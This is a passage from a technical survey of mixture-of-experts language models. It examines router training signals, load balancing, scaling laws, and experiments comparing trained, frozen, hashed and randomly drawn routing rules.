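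Even a router that received every expert's output would be slow to bring back a neglected expert. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which all the experts contribute according to their softmax probabilities. When an expert's probability p is small, the training signal for its score is proportional to p, and so is the effect of a score change on the probability. The probability therefore recovers at a rate proportional to p². With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, recovery from a probability of 0.1 percent takes about ten times as long as recovery from 1 percent.

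### Why balancing can't supply the comparison

Load balancing pushes tokens towards neglected experts, so it might seem to fill the gap. For the penalty that Fedus and colleagues use, the slope with respect to one token's score for expert j is

(αN/T) · p_j · (f_j − Σ_i p_i f_i)

where T is the number of tokens in the batch and f_j is the fraction of them that went to expert j. The formula contains probabilities and loads, but no expert outputs and no prediction errors. Two tokens with the same probabilities get the same push away from a busy expert, even if that expert is ideal for one and useless for the other. Yoon and colleagues show that the two penalties in the 2017 gate and the bias method in DeepSeek-V3 have the same limitation. A hospital that counts only how many patients each doctor sees can even out the queues, but it can't find out whether anyone saw the wrong doctor.

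Balancing trains a wider range of experts, and some tokens end up with better experts as a result. But it may leave individual routing decisions as concentrated as before. Xu and colleagues note that the router can assign nearly all of each token's probability to one expert while the totals across experts stay even, provided that expert varies across tokens.

A training run could supply the missing comparison directly only by sending the same token through other sets of experts of the same size and comparing the losses. Yoon and colleagues suggest doing this for a few sampled alternatives. This would use up some of the computation that sparse routing saves, and they leave open whether it is practical at the scale of a full training run. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Routing for Sparsely-Gated Mixture-of-Experts*, propose a way to give the router an update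 for every expert, with little overhead, although only a few experts run. The other experts' outputs aren't computed, so such an update has to rely on some kind of estimate.

### What a linear router can tell apart

A router that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix P can't treat very similar hidden states very differently. For two tokens with hidden states h_1 and h_2, the difference between their scores is P(h_1 − h_2), so

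‖P h_1 − P h_2‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h_1 − h_2‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If P at most doubles lengths, hidden states 0.1 apart have score vectors no more than 0.2 apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove a tighter version that uses mainly the directions in which hidden states actually vary, plus a remainder that is usually small.

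Tokens with similar router scores can have dissimilar hidden states. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's learned routers turn a hidden state of 7,168 numbers into 384 scores, so the hidden state can move in at least 6,784 independent directions without changing any score. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick plotted pairs of tokens from five models, similar hidden states always had similar scores, while dissimilar ones had scores that were sometimes close and sometimes far apart. The dimension count and the plots support only the "sufficient" part of their abstract's claim that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use.

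Similar scores can still produce different routes when two experts are nearly tied for the last place in the route. In one test, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 most important of 2,048 directions in the hidden state. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. The lower places in a route can therefore depend on minor details of the hidden state.

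Experts will correspond to subjects only to the extent that the model's hidden states already separate those subjects in directions the router uses. Balancing affects which directions the router uses. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts ξ average to zero. They use a simplified balance penalty, the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and an even split. When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the individual parts cancel in the average and only the scores from μ remain. The penalty is then close to zero only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. This shift changes neither the softmax nor the ranking, so what all tokens have in common has essentially no effect on routing.

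Suppose μ contributes scores of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 to three experts. The linear approximation gives probabilities of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, close to the true values of 0.437, 0.324 and 0.240. With scores of 3, 0 and −3, it gives 1.33, 0.33 and −0.67, which can't be probabilities. The proof therefore doesn't cover a router that has come to strongly favour one expert. Real training also has to reduce prediction errors, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the effect to appear only in part.

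They did find signs of it in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balance penalty. In its deeper layers, the tokens' hidden states grow more alike, and the router gives their shared direction little weight. Two models that balance their loads without a penalty, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, didn't show this. But both used a different training algorithm, Muon, which may itself change the hidden states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

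Ahrac and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using a pair of billion-parameter models that had the same starting weights and differed only in how they balanced the load. The average cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way, was about 0.6 with a balance penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 with a bias instead. The penalty updates every row on every token, so all the rows can pick up the tokens' common direction, μ. This is compatible with the router ignoring that direction, because if every row contains the same amount of μ, the rows look alike but μ has no effect on which expert is chosen.

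The shared-direction result may also explain why balancing over small batches tends to erase specialization. The balancing penalty pushes the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, and in a small batch that can include their subject.

### Predictions and open points

If these results carry over to large models, learned routing should help most on data with distinct clusters and add little elsewhere. Trained models should also contain better routes that need no more compute than the ones they use, because ordinary training doesn't search for them. Yoon and colleagues found such routes in four open models, mainly at tokens where the models' predictions were uncertain. Changing the balancing method may also reshape a router without affecting accuracy much. In Ahrac and colleagues' pair of models, the router's rows were far more alike with the penalty than without it,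 yet perplexity on the training text differed by only about half a percent.

Routers may still choose well enough for most text despite the missing signal, because all tokens share the same router rows and what a router learns from one token can carry over to similar ones. The equations don't quantify how much the missing signal affects accuracy. It is also unclear whether a large language model's hidden states form anything like the separate clusters in the proofs.

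Good accuracy also does not guarantee that each expert has a distinct function. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) examines when an accurate mixture also gives accurate estimates of its individual experts. Experts with similar outputs can be hard to tell apart even when their combined predictions are right. The paper's error bound worsens as experts become more alike, at a rate that depends on how many of them run at once.

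## Training experiments: sparse against dense models, one expert against several

Training experiments give strong evidence that sparse models use a fixed amount of computation well, though theory leaves some doubt about how well routers choose experts. When researchers add experts and keep the computation per token constant, the loss almost always falls. The gain is larger for recalling facts than for reasoning, and much of it may come from having more parameters, regardless of how the router chooses experts.

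Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, argue that a fair comparison must state the arithmetic per token, the active parameters and the total parameters. They trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models. Three of their designs need nearly the same arithmetic per token but range from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters. Most published experiments fix the arithmetic and let storage grow, which in effect leaves memory out of the comparison.

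### More experts for the same arithmetic

Shazeer and colleagues tested their 2017 layer on a standard collection of shuffled news sentences containing about 829 million words. Each model did about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, not counting the final layer that produces word probabilities. Four experts ran at each position, and the models differed only in how many experts were available.

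| Experts | Parameters (millions)* | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 | 35.7 |
| 1,024 | 1,079 | 34.6 |
| 4,096 | 4,303 | 34.1 |

*Leaving out the tables that turn words into vectors and back.

With four experts, all of them run on every word, so the router makes no selection. That model did about as well as dense networks using the same amount of computation, which had perplexities between 44.7 and 46.1. With 4,096 experts, perplexity was 24 percent lower than with four. Most of the improvement came at the smaller expert counts. Going from 4 to 32 experts lowered perplexity by 5.3 points, while going from 1,024 to 4,096 lowered it by half a point.

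After ten passes through the data, the mixture reached a perplexity of 34.1, compared with 34.7 for the best published model at the time, while using about 6 percent of the computation per word. The older model improved to 30.6 after 100 passes, but Shazeer and colleagues report no results for their own models at that length. They also trained a mixture that used nearly as much computation per word as the older model. It reached 28.0 in ten passes, so extra computation still helped a model that already had billions of parameters.

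The number of experts worth using depends on how much training text is available. On a corpus of 100 billion words, perplexity fell from 47.0 for a dense baseline to 28.9 with 65,536 experts, then rose slightly to 29.2 with 131,072. After training on a tenth of that text, the models with 16,384 and 65,536 experts both had a perplexity of 38.2.

### One expert against two

These were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. Fedus and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in transformers. They gave each model 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer and trained it to fill in missing pieces of text. The score after 100,000 training steps is the negative of the loss, so closer to zero is better. The last column shows how long each model took to reach −1.50.

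| Model | Capacity factor | Score | Examples per second | Hours to −1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, T5-Base | none | −1.731 | 1,600 | not reached |
| Dense, T5-Large | none | −1.550 | 470 | 131.1 |
| Two experts | 2.0 | −1.547 | 840 | 68.7 |
| Switch | 2.0 | −1.554 | 860 | 72.8 |
| Two experts | 1.25 | −1.559 | 790 | 80.7 |
| Switch | 1.25 | −1.553 | 910 | 65.0 |
| Two experts | 1.0 | −1.572 | 860 | 80.1 |
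| Switch | 1.0 | −1.561 | 1,000 | 62.8 |

At a capacity factor of 1.0, the switch model was both more accurate and faster. At 2.0, the two-expert model was more accurate by 0.007 nats, a difference of less than one percent in perplexity. Fedus and colleagues concluded that switch routing gave better results for the same training time. Faster steps can make up for learning slightly less from each one. The fastest switch model reached the threshold in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 for the best two-expert model, a saving of about 9 percent on one kind of processor.

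The capacity factor may have put the two-expert model at a disadvantage. At a factor of 1.0, Fedus and colleagues' formula provides one place per token across all the experts, but a two-expert router needs two. If they applied the formula unchanged to both models, at least half of the two-expert model's assignments didn't fit. At a factor of 2.0, the two models ran at nearly the same speed, which is consistent with this, and the two-expert model did slightly better. The experiment therefore showed that one expert per token can be enough to train a good model, which many had doubted, but it is weak evidence that one is better than two.

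The comparison with T5-Large tests whether adding experts works better than using more computation in a larger dense model. It is needed because beating T5-Base, which does the same arithmetic per token as the switch model, might only show that T5-Base is too small. T5-Large does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. After 100,000 steps its score was about the same as the switch models', but it took twice as long as the fastest of them to reach the threshold. The switch model needs more storage, because it has about 7.4 billion parameters and T5-Large has 0.74 billion.

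### A fitted law for sparse models

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted one at Amazon to mixtures with up to 79 billion parameters:

loss = 8.462/N^0.1048 + 88.32/D^0.2070 + 0.1828/(1 − S)^0.1249 + 0.7123/[(1 − S)^0.5567 · N^0.1702 · G^0.9513] + 0.3129

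Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of parameters that stay idle for a given token. G measures how finely the experts are split. With G = 1, an expert is as wide as the dense feed-forward layer it replaces, and with G = 4 it is a quarter as wide.

Take a model with 1 billion active parameters, 100 billion training tokens and G = 4. The data term and the constant add up to 0.780 whatever its total size. The other terms change as follows:

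| Total parameters | Share idle | Size term | Two sparsity terms | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50% | 0.897 | 0.207 | 1.88 |
| 10 billion | 90% | 0.758 | 0.257 | 1.79 |
| 33 billion | 97% | 0.669 | 0.305 | 1.75 |

Adding stored parameters lowers the size term by more than the larger idle share raises the sparsity terms. The largest model's perplexity is 12 percent lower than the smallest's, for about the same arithmetic per token. The gains diminish as the model grows, since going from 2 to 10 billion total parameters lowers the loss by 0.09 nats, and going from 10 to 33 billion lowers it by another 0.04. Doubling the active parameters in the 10-billion-parameter model would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats and double the arithmetic per token.

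The runs closely constrain only the exponents of D and G. The other fitted values can change together with little effect on the fit, so the separate terms aren't reliable estimates of separate causes. The overall trend is more reliable. Within the range that Sarkar and colleagues tested, the sparsest design always had the lowest predicted loss for a given amount of arithmetic. They found an optimal sparsity only when they included the limits of real hardware.

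Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found the same trend in more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They varied the share of active experts from 100 percent down to 0.8 percent, and the lowest share gave the lowest loss at every training budget. They measured the benefit as the computation a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computation the mixture needs. At a budget of 10^22 operations, their fitted law predicts a ratio of about 3.6 with 12.5 percent of the experts active and about 7.2 with 3.1 percent active. To test this, they trained a mixture with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters on a trillion tokens, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same text. The mixture reached a lower final loss with about a seventh of the computation.

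The benefit also grew with the training budget, which helps to explain why the largest open models are all sparse. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports the same pattern in video, where its models improved steadily as the number of experts grew and active compute stayed fixed.

### Why most designers chose several small experts

Fedus and colleagues compared one full-size expert with two full-size experts, so the two-expert model did more arithmetic. Later designers mostly asked how to divide a fixed amount of expert computation. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) tests this by comparing two versions of a transformer. One runs one of four experts per token, and the other runs two of eight experts that are each half as wide. Total parameters and arithmetic differ by less than 0.04 percent. Over three pairs of runs, the average validation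 loss was 5.225 with one expert and 5.124 with two, a reduction of about 10 percent in perplexity. The gap was nearly identical in each pair. But the models had only 27 million parameters and trained on only 20 million tokens, so the gap could be quite different in a large model.

Studies of larger models find that splitting experts helps up to a point, but they differ on where that point is. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), a granularity of 8 was best, and at 16 the overhead of routing outweighed the gain. Tian and colleagues went from 64 large experts to 512 small ones while keeping the amount of arithmetic constant. The loss fell and then rose, and was lowest at a granularity of around 12. Sarkar and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after a four-way split, although their fitted law predicts that it continues.

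These values aren't directly comparable because the papers define granularity differently. For hidden states of 6,000 numbers, the best experts would be 1,000 units wide in Tian and colleagues' study and 3,000 units wide in the 2024 paper.

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024), from Google DeepMind, splits experts as finely as possible. Each of its 1,048,576 experts has a single hidden unit, and 128 of them run per token. Scoring a million experts one by one would be slow, so the router splits its query in half and compares each half with 1,024 half-length keys. Each expert corresponds to one pair of half-keys, and its score is the sum of the two matches. With the same training budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, perplexity on web text was 18.31 for a dense model, 17.12 for a mixture with 128 full-size experts and 16.45 for the million tiny ones. The experiment replaced only one layer in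 the middle of each model, so the result doesn't show how a model made entirely of such layers would perform.

Using several small experts lowered the loss in these experiments. It also gives the router more possible combinations and lets training compare the selected experts with each other. The main drawbacks are routing overhead and the difficulty of keeping many experts in use. Tian and colleagues found that poor load balance shifts the best design back towards larger experts, so better balancing methods may be one reason expert counts have kept rising. The three recent open models that *KEEP* (2026) examines have 256 to 512 experts per layer.

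### Recalling facts and reasoning

Average loss hides large differences between tasks. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, separated recall from reasoning with two artificial tasks. In one, models memorised a phone book of random names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book a model could recall with 90 percent accuracy depended on its total parameters, and the number of active parameters made little difference. A mixture with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model ten times that size. In the other task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unseen network of 50 points. Accuracy on this task depended on the number of active parameters, and adding experts improved it little.

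Proofs by Jelassi and colleagues suggest why adding experts helps with memorisation more than with path problems. Suppose a model must memorise arbitrary labels for a million random inputs. A dense network needs about a million parameters, all of them active. A mixture can split the inputs among 100 experts, so that each memorises about 10,000 and the router only has to pick the right expert. If hidden states have 100 numbers, the mixture needs tens of thousands of active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A path problem doesn't divide up like this. In the one-layer model they analyse, attention has to pack the relevant connections into a single hidden state before any expert runs. If that state is too narrow, it loses information that no number of experts can recover.

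Jelassi and colleagues then trained ordinary language models on about 65 billion tokens. Mixtures roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on mathematics and common-sense tests. This doesn't mean that sparse models reason worse for the computation they use, because a mixture does far less arithmetic than a dense model of the same total size. Among models with equal perplexity, mixtures were better at world knowledge and about equal at reasoning.

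Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can reduce accuracy on some tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, running 2 to 16 of them, each model on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the training loss kept falling and scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, kept rising. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. Sparser models were better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but the best designs became denser as the number of active parameters increased. The same shift appeared in programming tests.

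Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters with 125 billion tokens. If that ratio holds at larger scales, a model with 218 billion parameters, the size of Command A+, would need about 4.4 trillion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that too many experts leave each one short of data, and they expect larger training sets to favour sparser models, even for reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores but didn't remove the peak, and neither did taking a majority vote over 128 answers. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights had similar effects, so sparsity isn't the only possible cause of such a gap.

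*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares dense models with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.5 billion parameters. It reports that the mixtures overfit more when training data is repeated, as can happen when fresh text is scarce.

The division between recall and reasoning is blurred. Both research groups used HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, but Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation and Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning. The switch models of 2021 fit the general pattern only partly. After further training on each task, the smaller one scored 30.7 percent on trivia questions, against 24.5 for T5-Base, and 32.8 on a set of hard science questions, against 35.5. But it also scored higher on Winogrande, 73.3 against 66.6, and that test measures common sense by asking what an ambiguous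 word refers to.

### Stored parameters and the choice among them

Adding experts increases the number of parameters the model stores and gives the router more experts to choose from. A lower loss could come from the extra parameters even if the router chose poorly, and these experiments can't show how much each change contributed.

The memorisation proof shows how much a model might gain from storage alone. Its inputs are random, so they contain no meaningful groups. The router only has to divide them into roughly equal shares and send each input to the same expert every time. If much of a language model's gain comes from memorising facts in this way, its accuracy could depend heavily on consistent routing even if the routes had very little meaning.

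Adding experts helps only if the router sends inputs to them. When Shazeer and colleagues trained their 256-expert model without either balancing penalty, its perplexity was 39.8, compared with 35.6 with both. That is no better than the balanced model with 32 experts, which has about a seventh of the parameters. The penalties lowered perplexity by spreading inputs across the experts, but they don't train the router to choose the expert that suits each input.

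When experiments split experts into smaller ones but keep the total size constant, extra parameters can't explain any improvement. The improvement could still come from the router choosing experts well, or just from having more possible combinations of experts, which might help even a crude routing rule. To tell these apart, researchers have to train the same set of experts with different routers, including one that ignores context or assigns tokens at random.

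## Training experiments that change only the routing rule

These experiments keep the number and size of the experts constant and change only how inputs reach them. A trained router usually does better than an arbitrary rule, but often by only a few percent of perplexity, as long as the arbitrary rule keeps sending the same kind of input to the same experts. Rules that ignore the input do much worse and can lose the whole benefit of having many experts.

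### Three kinds of random routing

Researchers use the term "random routing" for three rules that behave very differently.

A fresh draw picks experts at random every time, so the word "river" may go to expert 3 once and expert 7 the next time. A hash, as in DeepSeek-V4's first three layers, always sends each vocabulary entry to the same experts. It might divide the entry's number by the number of experts and use the remainder, so that with eight experts, entry 1,003 always goes to expert 3. A frozen projection is an ordinary router whose matrix keeps its random starting values throughout training. Its boundaries between experts are arbitrary, but tokens with similar hidden states still tend to go to the same experts.

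If routing draws a new random expert each time a token is processed, every expert trains on a random sample of all the text. Four experts then learn roughly the same function, each from a quarter of the tokens. A hash or a frozen projection gives each expert its own recurring set of inputs, so the experts can learn different things.

### Hashing words in large models

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the largest comparison of trained routing with hashing in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained 168 models, including dense ones, with up to 200 billion parameters, each on 130 billion tokens. The sparse models had between 2 and 512 experts and used one expert per token in most experiments.

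One set of experiments compared three routers. The first, S-BASE, combined a trained router with an algorithm that spreads each batch almost evenly over the experts. The second used reinforcement learning, treating the choice of expert as an action and rewarding the router when the model gave the correct next token a high probability. The third assigned each token to an expert by hashing its vocabulary entry. All three improved on dense models at every size tested. S-BASE was best throughout, followed by reinforcement learning and then the hash.

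So an unlearned rule that ignores context still provides some of the benefit of extra experts. Of the other two routers, the one trained with reinforcement learning performed worse than S-BASE, even though this method trains the selection itself and ordinary training does not. The very noisy training signal in reinforcement learning may have cancelled that advantage.

To see how the routers would compare in larger models, Clark and colleagues fitted this law to each one:

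log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

In the scaling law fitted by Clark and colleagues, the slope of log L against log Ê is b + c log N. Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters that act on a token, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at very high counts. The fitted b is negative and c is positive, so adding experts helps less as N grows and stops helping when N reaches 10^(−b/c). That point is 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 83 billion for hash routing. These figures are extrapolations, and Clark and colleagues expect longer training to raise them. Still, they suggest that a good router matters more in a large model than in a small one.

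The comparison doesn't isolate the value of context, because the hash also distributes tokens unevenly among the experts. For example, the expert assigned "the" has to process every occurrence of it.

### Frozen routers and trained hidden states

Frozen projections perform closer to trained routers. In *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) started from the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They gave each layer four experts, ran two per token and trained on about 6 billion tokens. They either trained the router, froze it at its starting values, or gave it new random weights at every training step. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) made a similar comparison with eight experts per layer, drawing new random scores each time the model ran. The table gives perplexities, which are comparable only within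 a row.

| Experiment | Trained router | Frozen router | Fresh draws | Dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Wikipedia in four languages | 9.91 | 9.81 | 11.75 | 10.83 |
| Fan and colleagues, English web text | 22.63 | 22.69 | 26.88 | 24.39 |
| Mohamud and colleagues, WikiText | 26.7 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 33.6 |

Frozen routers were within about one percent of trained ones. Fresh draws did worse than a dense model in every row. In the first two rows, the dense model has as many active parameters as the mixture. In the last, it does less arithmetic than the mixture, because it has one feed-forward network per layer where the mixture runs two experts of the same size.

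Fan and colleagues point out that the rest of the network can adapt to a frozen router, so the assignment in a frozen model need not be arbitrary. If two kinds of token should go to different experts, training can move their hidden states to opposite sides of the router's fixed boundary. The router in Mohamud and colleagues' model would have about 74,000 of the 521 million weights, leaving many others that can compensate.

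Self-routing, proposed by Mohamud and colleagues, has no router matrix. With eight experts, it uses eight of the 768 numbers in the hidden state as the experts' scores. WikiText perplexity was 27.4 when the method used the last eight numbers and 26.5 when it used eight chosen at random, against 26.7 for a trained router. Repeated runs with different seeds (the random numbers that set a model's starting weights) had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so these differences mean little. The network learned to put routing information in the eight numbers used for routing. After training, tokens clustered by expert much more clearly in those numbers than in others from the same hidden states.

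Self-routing also matched the trained router in a model with 2 billion total parameters, with a validation loss of 2.785 compared with 2.782. But these runs had no load-balancing penalty, which most real models use in some form. In a smaller model, adding the penalty lowered the loss from 2.842 to 2.821 for the trained router and only from 2.838 to 2.833 for self-routing. The trained router's perplexity was then about one percent lower. There was only one run of each kind, though the gap is about three times the variation between seeds in similar runs.

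### Results that favour a trained router

In two other experiments, freezing the router worsened results more. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters that run four of 16 experts per token. Perplexity was 12.91 with trained routers and 16.14 with frozen ones, a rise of 25 percent.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The frozen model trained 36 percent faster and used 29 percent less memory, but its routers had only about half a million weights, so freezing them alone can't account for such large savings. Perhaps the frozen version also blocked the training signal that normally passes back through the router to the hidden states. The hidden states then couldn't have adapted to the router, which would explain why this result differs from the others. This is a guess, and the frozen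 model may have done badly for some other reason.

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) argue that the form of routing has little effect on a language model's final quality. They ran 62 experiments, the main ones with models of 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer had 1,024 experts, each with one hidden unit. The router compressed the hidden state to 64 numbers and chose the experts whose reference vectors were closest to it in direction.

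They tried five versions of this router. One picked 12 experts at once, for example, and another picked four experts three times, updating the hidden state in between. Over three seeds each, all 15 runs finished with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, and a statistical test confirmed that the versions were equivalent to within about one point. All five versions learn where to send tokens, though, so this result shows only that several trained routers of the same family perform alike. The comparison with other rules looks different:

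| Rule | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Similarity router of nearly the same size | 33.14 |
| Similarity router, best of 15 runs | 33.93 |
| Dense model with the same active computation | 34.49 |
| Frozen random router | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position in the text | 36.04 |
| Similarity router, one expert per token | 36.14 |

The standard router has 5.3 times as many routing weights as the basic similarity router. Enlarging the similarity router to the same size removed two thirds of the gap between them, so most of the gap came from the difference in size.

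The arbitrary rules did 1.1 and 2.1 points worse than the best similarity router, which Ternovtsii and Bilak describe as a gradual decline. But the dense model, with about one ninetieth of the feed-forward weights, beat both arbitrary rules. The best similarity router beat the dense model by 0.56 points, and the standard router beat it by 1.73. Extra experts therefore helped only when the router was trained, and the type of router determined most of the gain. The rule that Ternovtsii and Bilak call a hash assigns experts by a token's position and uses no information about the word itself, so it can't be compared with the hash that Clark and colleagues used.

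Gu and colleagues also found a rule that outperforms the usual trained router, which has a separate matrix for every layer. Their rule shares one router matrix across each block of four consecutive layers, and it lowered perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29. Each layer still chooses its own experts, but a token's hidden state changes gradually, so neighbouring layers tend to choose corresponding experts. Forcing all the layers in a block of eight to use the same route raised perplexity to 13.34.

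Part of this gain may come from balancing, because only the ordinary model had a balance penalty. In that comparison, average accuracy on eight tests was 2.1 points higher with shared routers. The gain was only 0.6 points when both models had the penalty and 1.6 points when neither did. With 16 billion parameters and no penalty in either model, sharing routers raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.4 to 50.3 percent. An ordinary trained router is evidently not the best rule available, even for the same amount of computation.

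### Routing whole examples

A fixed routing rule does real harm if the inputs it groups together have nothing in common. In *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023) added small experts to two already trained networks, a T5 language model and an image classifier. Their routers assigned each example as a whole. They trained the language model on eight language-understanding datasets and the classifier on images from six domains, such as sketches and photographs, and repeated each experiment five times.

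| Rule | Language score | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the example | 66.9 | 52.4 |
| One expert for everything | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Trained switch router | 78.2 | 60.0 |
| Expert chosen by dataset or domain | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Soft merging | 81.6 | 62.0 |

Hashing examples was much worse than having a single expert. When a rule hashes words, the expert that trained on "river" also processes "river" in use. But when a rule hashes examples, it sends each new one to an expert that trained on an arbitrary eighth of the language data, or a sixth of the image data, and is no better suited to it than any other expert.

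The trained switch router did no better than a single expert on the language tasks, and on images it did worse than sorting by domain. Muqeeth and colleagues attribute this to the poor training signal that reaches a router when only one expert runs. Their alternative, soft merging, averages the weights of all the experts in proportion to the router's probabilities, then runs the merged expert. Every expert affects the output, so the router gets a signal about all of them. Soft merging improved the results, which supports the theoretical argument that routers lack information about experts they don't select. Merging is practical only because each example needs just one merged expert. A separate merge for every token would take about as much computation as running all the experts.

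### Balancing as part of the rule

A balancing method also changes where tokens go, and its effect on accuracy varies. In a model with four experts per layer that routed whole sequences, Fan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 10.67 both with and without a balancing penalty, although some layers relied on only a few experts without it. In Gu and colleagues' ordinary model, removing the penalty raised average accuracy slightly, from 47.5 to 48.0 percent. But without balancing, the 256-expert model that Shazeer and colleagues trained in 2017 lost roughly two fifths of its advantage over dense models. Leaving most experts unused may do more harm in a model that has many of them.

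The number of tokens over which a method balances the load matters more than the method itself. Qiu and others showed in 2025 that many public training programs balance the load separately for the tokens on each processor, that in large runs those tokens often come from a single sequence, and that balancing within one sequence keeps experts from specializing in a subject.

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built an experiment to measure this. They trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages, German and seven from Asia or the Middle East, chosen for their different scripts. Each model had one layer with 32 experts and ran four per token, so every language could have four experts of its own.

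They measured purity and utilization. Purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. Utilization is the sum of the experts' shares of the tokens, with each share capped at an even split. If 16 tokens are split 7, 4, 3 and 2 among four experts, the cap is 0.25 and utilization is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.125, or about 0.81.

Falke and colleagues tested 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and number of sequences. When they balanced within single sequences, any gain in utilization came with a loss of purity. Balancing over up to 64 sequences largely removed this conflict, and the validation loss fell as both measures improved. The penalty, the bias method and two methods that calculate an even assignment of tokens all worked well when they balanced over enough sequences. Qiu and others found that the bias method and the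 penalty performed equally well when both balanced over the same number of tokens, and Falke and colleagues confirmed this. The advantage that DeepSeek had reported for the bias method probably came from balancing over more tokens.

Capacity limits can undo the benefit of specialization, because an expert that specializes in one language receives more tokens than its limit allows when a small local batch is mostly in that language. With strict limits, strong balancing within small batches gave the lowest loss, even though it prevented specialization.

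### Why small tests can miss a difference

Most of these comparisons used models thousands of times smaller than the leading open ones, and the testbed study gives a reason to distrust their null results. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 designs on an ordinary mix of text, validation loss no longer tracked utilization and purity. Small models trained on ordinary text can therefore have similar losses even when their routers behave very differently.

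The differences did appear in a larger model. Falke and colleagues trained versions with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every version, but balancing over more sequences clearly lowered the loss. The improvement was greatest on mathematics and scientific papers, which suggests that specialized experts help most on specialized text.

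Fan and colleagues ran each experiment only once. This is a serious weakness in their comparison of frozen and trained routers, where the gap was about one percent, but it matters much less for fresh draws, which raised perplexity by 19 to 30 percent. Ternovtsii and Bilak also ran their frozen and position-based rules only once, but the losses were at least four times the largest variation they saw between seeds.

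Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a large effect on a few of them. It may also rank models differently from other tests. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's study, the similarity router with the best perplexity scored worst of three on two multiple-choice tests, although all their models scored near chance. Gu and colleagues' larger model with shared routers gained 5.7 points on common-sense questions and lost 0.7 on trivia, a difference that a single loss figure would not have shown.

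The main reply to the concern about size is that experts adapt to whatever stable rule they train with, and a large model has even more weights that can adapt. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite work by Aquino-Michaels on gates in attention layers, where random frozen gates were 2.2 percent worse than trained ones in a 31-million-parameter model and equally good in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Those gates don't choose among experts, so the two cases are only loosely comparable. Gu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. After 1.25 percent of training, they restricted their model to the 500 most common paths through its 24 layers for the rest of the run. Final accuracy was 48.9 percent, against 48.7 percent with no restriction.

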